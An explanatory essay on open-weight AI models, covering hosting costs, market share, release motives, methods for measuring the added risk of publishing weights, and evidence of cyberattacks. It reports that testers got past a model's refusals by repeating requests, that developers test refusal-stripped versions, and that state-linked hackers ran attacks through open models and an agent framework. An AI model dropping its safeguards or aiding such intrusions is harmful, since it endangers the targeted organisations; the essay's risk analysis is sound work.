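People who download a model today can use it but cannot improve on it, the blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He was among those who objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. At the time, they expected AI to consist of clever algorithms, so that anyone who had the model "could be their own frontier lab". Progress turned out to depend on enormous amounts of computing power.

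Outside developers had built 113,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by January 2026, according to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026), and many of these are presumably better than the original at some narrow task. Openness also helps other well-funded developers. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes an architecture similar to that of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had published. But Moonshot had chips and staff that a university department lacks, so openness adds only a few developers to the small group that can build such models.

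### What it costs to run one

Anyone with a model's weights needs no permission to run it, but may not be able to afford to. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same number as K3. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for access to it, a third less than it charged for K3, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

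Suppose a firm of 50 people sends the model 30 million tokens each working day and gets 10 million back, a plausible volume for staff who use coding tools regularly. Moonshot would charge $60 for the input and $100 for the output, or $160 a day. To run the model itself, the firm could rent the 32 H100 chips on which Hyperstack ran K3, at $64 an hour. Ten hours would cost $640, four times Moonshot's charge, and leaving the machines on overnight would bring that to about $1,540. The firm would also have to pay somebody to keep the system working. The $64 rate is interruptible, which means Hyperstack can take the machines back.

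The two costs would be equal if the firm used four times as many tokens, but the rented machines would then have to produce about 1,100 output tokens a second for ten hours. The Hugging Face user who ran K3 on 16 newer chips got 17 tokens a second from a single request. A server can process many requests together, so its total output is much higher, but the firm would need the equivalent of 65 such requests running at once all day. A university with 20,000 people could reach that volume if each of them used 8,000 tokens a day, which is a few conversations with a chatbot. So a large university might reasonably run a model of this size, provided that demand is steady and the machines can keep up. A small firm would do so only for a non-financial reason, such as having data that it may not send to anyone else.

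Smaller models are more realistic for such a firm. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best one for a single graphics chip scores 23 points below. Muse Spark Open, which Meta published on 15 October 2026, has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

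### Hosts, platforms and the software on top

Most users of open weights buy access from a host, and publication spreads control the most through these hosts. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* reports that Meta named seven services that offered the model, including Groq, Together AI and Nebius. If one of them raises its price, goes down or closes a customer's account, the customer can get the same model from another. One letter from the US government took Claude Fable 5 offline, but to withdraw Muse Spark Open, the government would have to order every host to stop, including Nebius, which has its headquarters in Amsterdam.

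A developer can still restrict hosts through its licence. Any company with affiliated revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Meta before it sells access to Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Moonshot sets the same threshold for K3.1 Pro. These terms bind the large, law-abiding hosts on which most customers rely, though they will not stop criminals. DeepSeek's licence has no such threshold, so DeepSeek gives up more control than Meta, although both call their models open.

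Publishing weights also makes the platforms that host them important. Hugging Face hosts more than three million models and has 18 million users, and 200,000 companies rely on it to find and deploy models. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads, according to Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026). On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy the platform for $12.93 billion. Six weeks earlier, it had signed the industry letter on open weights. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* points out that the letter recommends open weights partly as protection against dependence on a single provider.

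Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting every model builder and every make of chip. Critics replied that Nvidia could keep that promise and still make models on the platform run best on its own hardware. According to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, the US Justice Department is looking into whether the purchase would put one of the main channels for distributing AI under Nvidia's control. The inquiries may not lead to any action.

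Nvidia could not use Hugging Face to shut anybody out completely. People who already have a copy of a model keep it, and Meta also distributes Muse Spark Open through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The likelier danger is that Nvidia would steer developers' choices, since developers tend to use whatever is easiest to find and quickest to set up.

The last layer is the software between the model and the user, often called a harness. It determines what the model can see, remember and do. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues that power is moving to this layer as models become interchangeable. Krikorian compares users to farmers who owned their tractors while the manufacturer controlled the software. A person whose assistant has two years of their correspondence stored in one company's format will find it hard to leave,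 even if the underlying model is public. Open weights help somewhat because anyone can build a rival harness without asking a model developer first, but they don't help users get their stored data out of the old one.

### A third of the work for 4% of the money

Krikorian also writes that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work and about 4% of the money. Both figures come from Mozilla's 2026 report and describe something much narrower than the world's AI work, but supporters of open weights have repeated them widely.

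The "third" is a share of the tokens that pass through OpenRouter, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026). OpenRouter is a service that lets developers use many companies' models through one account. The Open Source Initiative instead cites 20% of tokens from the same Mozilla report, alongside the same 4% of revenue.

Nagle and Yue's study probably explains the discrepancy. They combined OpenRouter's usage and price records with benchmark scores, and found that closed models had 80% of the tokens and over 95% of the revenue. That leaves open models with 20% of the tokens and over 4% of the revenue. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* reports that the data run from May to September 2025. Mozilla seems to have combined a more recent usage figure, its "third", with an older revenue figure, although it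 may have another source for the 4%.

More recent data from elsewhere suggest the combination is about right anyway. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a similar gateway. In June 2026, open-weight models handled 29% of its tokens, up from 11% in April, but accounted for under 4% of the spending, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Anthropic's models handled 32% of the tokens and accounted for 61% of the spending, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. On these figures, customers paid at least ten times as much for an average closed token as for an average open one. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter had open weights, by Mozilla's count.

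But gateways are an unusual part of the market. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of spending on model use, and Nagle told Eastwood that it attracts people who like to switch between models. Nagle and Yue leave out chatbot subscriptions, which would probably raise the closed share, and models that people run on their own machines, which would raise the open share by an unknown amount. Ramp, a business payments company, has data on a broader set of firms. Of its customers that buy AI, 6.1% paid for a platform that serves open models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Both shares are low, though they leave out firms that reach open models through an ordinary cloud account.

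Many developers try open models, but fewer depend on them. In a survey that Mozilla commissioned, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had put one into a working product, compared with 63% for closed models. The obstacles they named most often were infrastructure costs, security and compliance concerns, and maintenance. Only 17% said the models were not good enough.

The 4% is less of a failure than it sounds, because anyone can host a published model and competition pushes its price down towards the cost of the computing. The low revenue reflects savings for buyers, which are a large part of what supporters of open weights want. But this revenue has to pay for the next model unless somebody else does.

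### The right to exit

Supporters respond to the low market share by arguing that an open alternative can protect even people who never use it. If customers can leave cheaply, a seller has to treat them well enough to keep them. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, bases this argument on the theory of contestable markets, which William Baumol and other economists developed around 1980. According to the theory, even a monopolist will behave competitively if rivals can enter and leave its market without losing much money.

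Alderson concedes that the theory fits AI badly in one respect, because a company that trains a frontier model spends a fortune it can never recover. The theory fits hosting better, because a company that sells access to a published model doesn't have to pay for training and can use its chips for something else if the business fails. So open weights make it easy to start hosting models but no easier to start building them.

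The evidence that customers' ability to switch to open models restrains closed developers is mixed. Nagle and Yue found that closed models cost six times as much on average, and that many customers chose a closed model when an open one was cheaper and better on benchmarks. They estimate that customers across the market could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching in such cases. The estimate leaves out the cost of switching, and benchmarks don't measure some things buyers care about, such as reliability and a contract with a large company. Tunguz (2025), an investor, interprets OpenRouter's data as showing that closed providers keep their pricing power for the most important work. Such a large price gap should not have lasted if the threat of switching were very effective.

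Falling average prices are not good evidence either. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% in July 2026. But that average falls whenever customers move to cheaper models, even if no seller cuts its prices.

Open models more plausibly limit how much closed developers can charge. Alderson thinks that if closed developers raised their prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of people would leave, especially those with less demanding work. Developers know this and do not impose such an increase, so the claim is hard to test with price data. It seems right for work that an open model can do adequately. The limit is weaker where only the best model will do, and it does not protect customers who negotiate individually, because the seller can charge more to those least able to leave.

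Being able to leave a closed model matters for more than prices. Alexander thinks that open weights are the only way for an AI to be truly the user's property, and that they could decide whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". A customer who loses access to a closed model can move to an open one, but has to prepare in advance. Nagle notes that companies build a whole ecosystem around one closed model, which makes it costly to leave. Krikorian advises keeping an open model integrated and ready for use even while relying on a closed one. A firm that has not done this is free to switch, but cannot do so in an emergency.

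### Openness as a business strategy

The best-known sceptics are David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker, who made their case in *Open (For Business)* (2023) and in *Nature* (2024). They accept that open models can offer transparency and that people can reuse and extend them, but argue that this does not make the industry more democratic, because openness leaves most computing power, data, skilled labour and development tools with the largest technology companies.

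They also argue that openness can serve those companies. Meta created PyTorch, the free software most researchers use to build models, and can easily add what outsiders build with it to its own systems. A company that gives a model away can sell what people need to use it, such as cloud computing. Companies also appeal to openness when they lobby against regulation, so that rules written with hobbyists in mind also spare some of the richest firms in the world.

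Much that has happened since supports them. Jordamøn describes how free Qwen models brought developers to Alibaba's paid cloud service, and Nvidia campaigned for open weights weeks before agreeing to buy the main place where people get them. But part of their account is out of date. In 2023 the leading open models came from Meta, one of the giants they criticised. By late 2026 several of the best came from much smaller companies, including Moonshot and Mistral.

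A release has the same effect even if the company's motive is selfish. A hospital that runs Qwen on its own servers is independent of Alibaba, whatever Alibaba hoped to gain. But the motive affects future releases, because a company that publishes for business reasons will stop when those reasons change.

### Dependence on a few donors

Alibaba shows how this can happen. Its Qwen family is the most downloaded in the world, but in September 2025 it released Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, only through its own services, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*. By April 2026, Jordamøn was describing a settled pattern in which Alibaba published models in "developer-friendly sizes" and sold access to the most capable ones. The company wants $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. Qwen4-Max, the flagship released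 on 16 November 2026, also came without weights. Alibaba has promised smaller open models from the same series but hasn't given their names, sizes or release date, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026).

Meta has changed its policy on open weights twice. After years of releasing the weights of its Llama models, it launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. It then released open weights for a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, in August and for a version of Muse Spark in October. Mark Zuckerberg again argues that advanced AI should not be concentrated among a few companies. He may well mean it, but a university planning for the next five years cannot count on Meta to keep releasing open models.

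When a developer stops publishing weights, people keep the models they already have, but those models become less useful as an alternative to closed ones. Alderson compares open weights to generic drugs, which keep the price of branded drugs down. But a generic drug works as well in ten years as it does today, while an open model that nobody replaces falls further behind closed models every few months. As that gap grows, closed developers can charge more.

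So far, other developers have filled the gaps. While Alibaba kept its best models closed, Moonshot released K3 and K3.1 Pro, and Mistral released Large 4. The supply of open models would be in real danger only if most of the remaining developers stopped releasing them at about the same time. That could happen if models became too expensive to train and give away, or if one government told the developers to stop.

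### Chinese leadership

The second possibility is more worrying because so many of the developers releasing open models are in one country. Seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten for August 2026 were Chinese. In practice, a business in Brazil often has to choose between closed American models and open Chinese ones.

Open weights still spread control over use. Moonshot cannot switch off a copy of K3 running in São Paulo the way Anthropic switched off Fable, and neither can Beijing or Washington. A Brazilian company is therefore more independent if it runs a Chinese open model itself than if it uses a closed model from China or the United States. It does not have this protection if it uses the Chinese model through Moonshot's own service.

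Control over supply has moved to China more than it has spread. The Chinese developers decide what to train next, what to train it on and whether to publish it, and China has drafted export rules that may affect publication. Nagle warns that poorer countries will turn to open models, and that if these come only from China, American influence may shrink as it did where China paid for infrastructure in Africa and Asia. According to Jordamøn, a March 2026 report for the US Congress described a loop in which open models attract developers, who then become tied to Chinese cloud services.

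The concern about cloud services is weaker for models that anyone may host, since a developer in Kenya can run Qwen on an American or European cloud. The concern about supply is harder to answer. Two governments with power over the supply of advanced AI are probably better for everyone else than one, because a country that falls out with one can turn to the other. That is still far from the wide distribution of power that OpenAI's founders had in mind in 2015. Getting closer to it would take more developers outside both countries, of which Mistral is the main example today.

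## How can the added risk of releasing weights be measured?

Publishing weights gives many more people control over how they use AI, but little say over who builds the next model. Whether that control justifies publication depends partly on the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what is already possible with closed models and other existing tools. Counting every crime committed with an open-weight model would overstate this risk, because some of the criminals would otherwise have used a closed model, an older tool or their own skill.

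Estimates of the added risk usually start from a method that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues adapted from computer security in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Several of them worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, though they wrote in their own names.

### Six steps and two verdicts

The method has six steps:

1. Name the threat: who would do the harm, with what resources, and how.
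2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with older tools and with closed models.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Working through the steps can show that an alarming ability adds little risk. For example, an open model can write a convincing fraudulent email, but email filters already catch such messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. None of those six showed on its own that open models add risk, though their findings may still be correct.

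Kapoor and colleagues then applied the method to two harms themselves. For cybersecurity, they chose a narrow task, the automated search for flaws in software. Attackers had done this for years with fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks, and with free kits such as Metasploit. Defenders used the same tools, and many companies paid outsiders to report flaws. The researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for this work. They also doubted that keeping models closed would help much, because a developer can hardly distinguish an attacker looking for a flaw from an engineer who wants to fix it. They judged the marginal risk to be low, but added that other cyber threats, such as writing malware, need separate analysis.

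Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite verdict for NCII, calling the marginal risk considerable. The existing risk was already serious. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and a Telegram bot had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models added to this risk because people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and once somebody shared the resulting variant, others with no special skill could use it. Users could also easily get around an open model's guardrails, whereas the developer of a closed model could block such requests. There were already several documented cases of real harm. Defence looked hard too, since the models ran on an ordinary laptop or even a phone, although platforms could still remove the variants and the images.

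The two verdicts differ partly because evidence was plentiful for NCII and missing for software flaws, and partly because the two kinds of misuse work differently. A request for a nude picture of a named person is easy to recognise as likely abuse, so a closed service can refuse it with little effect on anyone else, but most requests to find a bug are legitimate. A model that finds flaws also helps the software's owner, whereas an image generator doesn't help the person pictured.

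Both verdicts date from February 2024, when Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion XL were prominent open models. The cyber verdict was more likely to go out of date, because it rested on an absence of evidence and on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, so what they have added to cyberattacks needs a separate assessment. The NCII verdict rested on harm that had already happened, with models that nobody can withdraw.

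### The quantity to estimate

The six steps lead to a judgement in words. Written as a formula, the quantity behind that judgement is:

added harm = (attempts × success rate × damage) with the release − (attempts × success rate × damage) without it

Attempts are the number of times people try to do the harm in a set period, such as a year. The success rate is the share of attempts that work, and damage is the average harm per success. Existing defences lower the second product, and new defences can lower the first.

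Separating the three factors is useful because a release can raise one without changing the others. A tool that makes an attack easier but no more effective raises the number of attempts, and this is much of what happened with intimate images. A model that helps a skilled intruder get further into a network raises the success rate or the damage. Testing a model's ability gives some information about the success rate but almost none about how many people will try.

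Researchers have begun to estimate these factors for cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out scenarios such as ransomware attacks on small businesses, estimates the risk without AI, and calculates how much risk AI adds if all attackers use it fully. The general method, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), takes its baseline from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement. These estimates cover the effect of AI as a whole, so isolating the effect of publishing one model's weights requires a different baseline.

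An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a company is considering releasing a model that could help with ransomware attacks, and each successful attack costs its victim $200,000.

| Situation (all figures invented) | Attempts a year | Success rate | Total damage | What the new release adds to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 5% | $10 million | $14 million |
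| Closed models only | 1,200 | 6% | $14.4 million | $9.6 million |
| Closed models and earlier open ones | 1,500 | 7% | $21 million | $3 million |
| The same, plus the new release | 1,600 | 7.5% | $24 million | |

The company can report that its model increases damage by 14%, and a critic can report 140%. Both have calculated correctly, but they are answering different questions. The third row is the right baseline for deciding whether this company should release this model, because it describes the world in which the company holds the model back. The second row is the right baseline for deciding whether developers in general should publish weights, and the first is the right one for assessing what AI has done to small businesses.

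Developers have not settled on one baseline for measuring added risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several possible baselines, including human performance, the models available in an earlier year, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. A workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether the baseline includes other AI models. A reader who sees only the phrase "low marginal risk" therefore cannot tell what the developer has claimed.

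Percentages can mislead even when the baseline is clear. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

### How small increases add up

Comparing a new model with all existing models is natural for a single release decision, but it can hide a large total increase in risk when many developers release models in turn, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose each release adds 10% to the risk before it. After eight releases, the risk is 1.1 to the power 8, or about 2.14 times its original level, although no developer reported an increase of more than 10%. The eighth release alone adds about 19% of the original risk, nearly twice as much as the first.

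Eight releases may not take long when several developers are publishing weights. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily let overall risk grow exponentially, and calls the practice "a slippery slope" for open-weight releases in particular. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, agree that small increases can compound into large ones and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. This concession is notable because Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, is an open-weight developer.

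The 10% is only an illustration, and risk does not have to compound like this. A model that nearly duplicates an existing one may add almost no risk, and defences improve between releases. But a developer that measures only the risk added since the previous release would not notice if risk did compound. Developers could fix this by also reporting the increase over a fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2023. In the example, the eighth developer would report that total risk had risen by 114%.

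Developers reply that the baseline rises anyway. Closed models keep improving, criminals get around some of their safeguards, and other companies publish weights. A developer that holds its model back therefore gives up the benefits of release and may prevent very little harm. Williams and colleagues found this kind of reasoning, explicitly or implicitly, in the safety policies of at least six companies in October 2025. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI stayed more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy at the time said that in such a case the added risk from its own model "would be small".

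The reply has some force for open weights, because an earlier open model stays available however responsibly everyone behaves afterwards. But according to Williams and colleagues, a second model of equal ability adds to misuse unless bad actors know about the first, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They doubt that the first two conditions always hold and think the third is unlikely. A closed model is also an imperfect substitute for an open one, because its developer may notice the misuse and close the account.

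A deeper problem is that every developer can make the same argument by pointing to the others. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes companies that each behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who was exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. So even when the argument gives one company a sound reason to publish, it can be a poor reason for a government to let every company publish, because a rule that binds all developers would slow the rise of the baseline.

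### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before a release, a developer cannot observe the attacks that the release would enable, but it can try to find out the worst that somebody could do with the weights. This requires testing modified versions as well as the finished model, which may refuse a dangerous request that a modified version would answer. OpenAI ran the best-known test of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

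In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of a capable attacker modifying an open-weight model. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. They tested a version of the model that no longer refused harmful requests, and others trained to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

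They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. The open models' results were a baseline for what anyone could already download. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level of dangerous capability defined in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it should be below that level too.

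In biology, the specially trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but usually by a small margin. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, helped run four more tests. On these, the model's average score was about the same as o3's and three to five points above DeepSeek's.

The hacking tests included puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program, and five small simulated networks. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on these tests, and the extra training helped very little. On the networks, all the models scored zero unless given hints. Most of their failures came from poor time management, misuse of tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model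 would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for a well-funded attacker studying public code offline, but it would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability and did not advance the cyber frontier, and OpenAI published the weights. This test was much more thorough than the common practice of measuring how often the released model refuses. But the conclusion holds only for the models of August 2025. Poor time management and clumsy use of tools are general weaknesses, so broader improvements in models can remove them without special training in hacking.

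The comparisons are biased in both directions. OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so it underestimated their worst case and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. But in biology, it compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get by tricking the closed model. If o3's safeguards stop some attackers, the true baseline is lower and the release adds more than the comparison suggests. OpenAI also compared the models only on test scores. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b, so releasing gpt-oss-120b gave people with much less hardware a model with similar scores. That could raise the number of attempts at misuse even if the success rate stays the same.

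The main criticism is that OpenAI set its own standard. METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. It could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make in 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered its six most urgent points settled except for one, a request for clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process", and later said that it had internal thresholds for biology, which it did not share.

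OpenAI defended the arrangement in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment and skill to repeat such an experiment, so the company thought it more productive to have outsiders check its method. This is reasonable, but outsiders could check only how OpenAI had measured the model, not whether the result was low enough. Other companies share this problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it reviewed below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms outsiders can verify.

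In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel add that comparing a model with whatever else exists ties the decision to "a moving target". Wallace and colleagues had already warned that a series of releases could push the frontier to dangerous levels without any one of them looking like a clear jump, and they advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Özcan and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. They are right that the bar was internal, but when a developer publishes its test, critics can at least dispute it.

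A worst-case test can also overlook more dangerous scenarios. METR noted that OpenAI had not considered an actor with more resources than its imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights. Tse and colleagues note that one expert team can produce an unsafe version that thousands of ordinary users then download, so the users' lack of skill offers little protection. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's parliament that such tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

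### What the measurement leaves out

A developer could not decide whether to publish from an estimate of added harm alone, even a perfect one. Kapoor and colleagues say their method cannot weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk, or measure what is lost by withholding a model. The formula includes some benefits, because the success rate of attacks falls if defenders use the model to fix flaws. It leaves out lower prices, better research and models for neglected languages.

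The formula also omits concentration of control. It counts what wrongdoers do, but much of the value of open weights lies in what they prevent governments and companies from doing, such as switching off a hospital's model. These events are rare, so past frequencies are of little use in estimating their likelihood. The cumulative problem also applies to decisions to withhold weights. If each developer withholds its model because that one release would add some risk and relieve concentration only slightly, nobody publishes weights, though no single decision seems to have caused this outcome.

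Unreported harms are harder still, because they distort even the part that the formula covers. Companies may keep quiet about a break-in, and a person may never learn that a sexual image of them exists. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the decentralised use of open-weight models makes it hard to follow their spread, uses and effects, and therefore to compare their harms and benefits. A closed developer can find abuse in its own records and report it publicly, but somebody who runs a model at home leaves no such record. A simple count of known cases will therefore tend to make closed models look worse than open ones.

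If a smaller share of cases comes to light after a release, this can completely hide an increase in abuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 cases of some abuse happen each year, mostly on monitored services, and half come to light. After a release there are 200 cases a year, many on private machines, and only a quarter come to light. Investigators count 50 cases both times, although the true number has doubled.

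## How much have open-weight models added to cyberattacks?

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models in cybersecurity to be low, and they knew of no attacker who had successfully used one to find software flaws. By late 2026, investigators had found that attackers used Chinese open-weight models in several large hacking campaigns, but they had found much less evidence that publishing the weights made those campaigns possible.

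### What the models can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. It estimates that the open-weight models lag 4 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking ability.

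AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The 18 easiest would suit someone with a technical job and little knowledge of security, and the eight hardest normally require ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

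The second kind was the cyber range, a simulated company network in which the model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One range has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model even at its release.

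AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or could not sustain such a long task. The ranges also have no defenders watching for intruders, so a model that does well on one might still fail against a well-defended company.

For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. On these figures, that time has shrunk by about a third.

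AISI cautions that the tests cover only cyber capabilities and do not predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. If the same lag applied to that jump, open models would catch up between August and November.

In July, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench but was far behind the leading American models, The Decoder reported. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly ran the test, which covers 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that K3 never achieved it, whereas the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. So a model can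 be a few months behind on a broad set of tasks and still fail completely at the hardest ones.

The gap may have narrowed quickly after that. On 14 August Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. The company had trained the model to do this by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay suggests that Z.ai took its own warning seriously, though developers have some reason to advertise how powerful their models are. Three days later Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which sells a competing closed model, warned that open models of this kind would probably speed up attacks considerably.

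### What the models refuse

A capable model is less useful to an attacker if it refuses to help. V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's narrow tasks, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks when the non-profit SaferAI evaluated it in August. According to the design firm ZURB, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

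This contrast, now a standard example of the danger of open weights, reflects Z.ai's policy, because SaferAI ran GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own API, where Z.ai could have screened requests. A closed model with an equally lax policy would have produced the same result. Openness matters if Z.ai tightens its policy, because the company could then block attackers on its own service but not those who hosted the model themselves, as CAISI points out in its assessment of GLM-5.2. The security company Irregular tested a copy of GLM-5.2 that it hosted itself. Its report, *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, describes strong ability in several skills, including writing custom exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw.

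### Recorded attacks

Also in August, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and to develop malicious software. According to a news agency report that NDTV carried, TeamT5 had obtained scripts and logs that show hackers using DeepSeek at several stages of their operations. One group, Grimfengxi, used it to write exploits, and another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek, though TeamT5 could not always identify the model. The firm had recorded no attacks with Kimi K3, which it thought too expensive for hackers to run.

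The doubling is a before-and-after comparison, so it does not show what the groups would have done without AI. They may also have hired more people or received new orders, and TeamT5 may have become better at spotting them.

The largest campaign on record began on 17 October. In 11 days, an espionage group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms. The American security company CrowdStrike calls the group Vapor Panda and links it to China. The group used ARTEX, a free program that directs language models through a penetration test, a normally authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek and a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked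 attacks*.

Accounts of how many of these attacks succeeded differ widely:

| Status | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Targeted | More than 200 |
| Compromised, either confirmed or judged so with moderate confidence | About 140 |
| Confirmed activity by the intruders after they got in | 9 |

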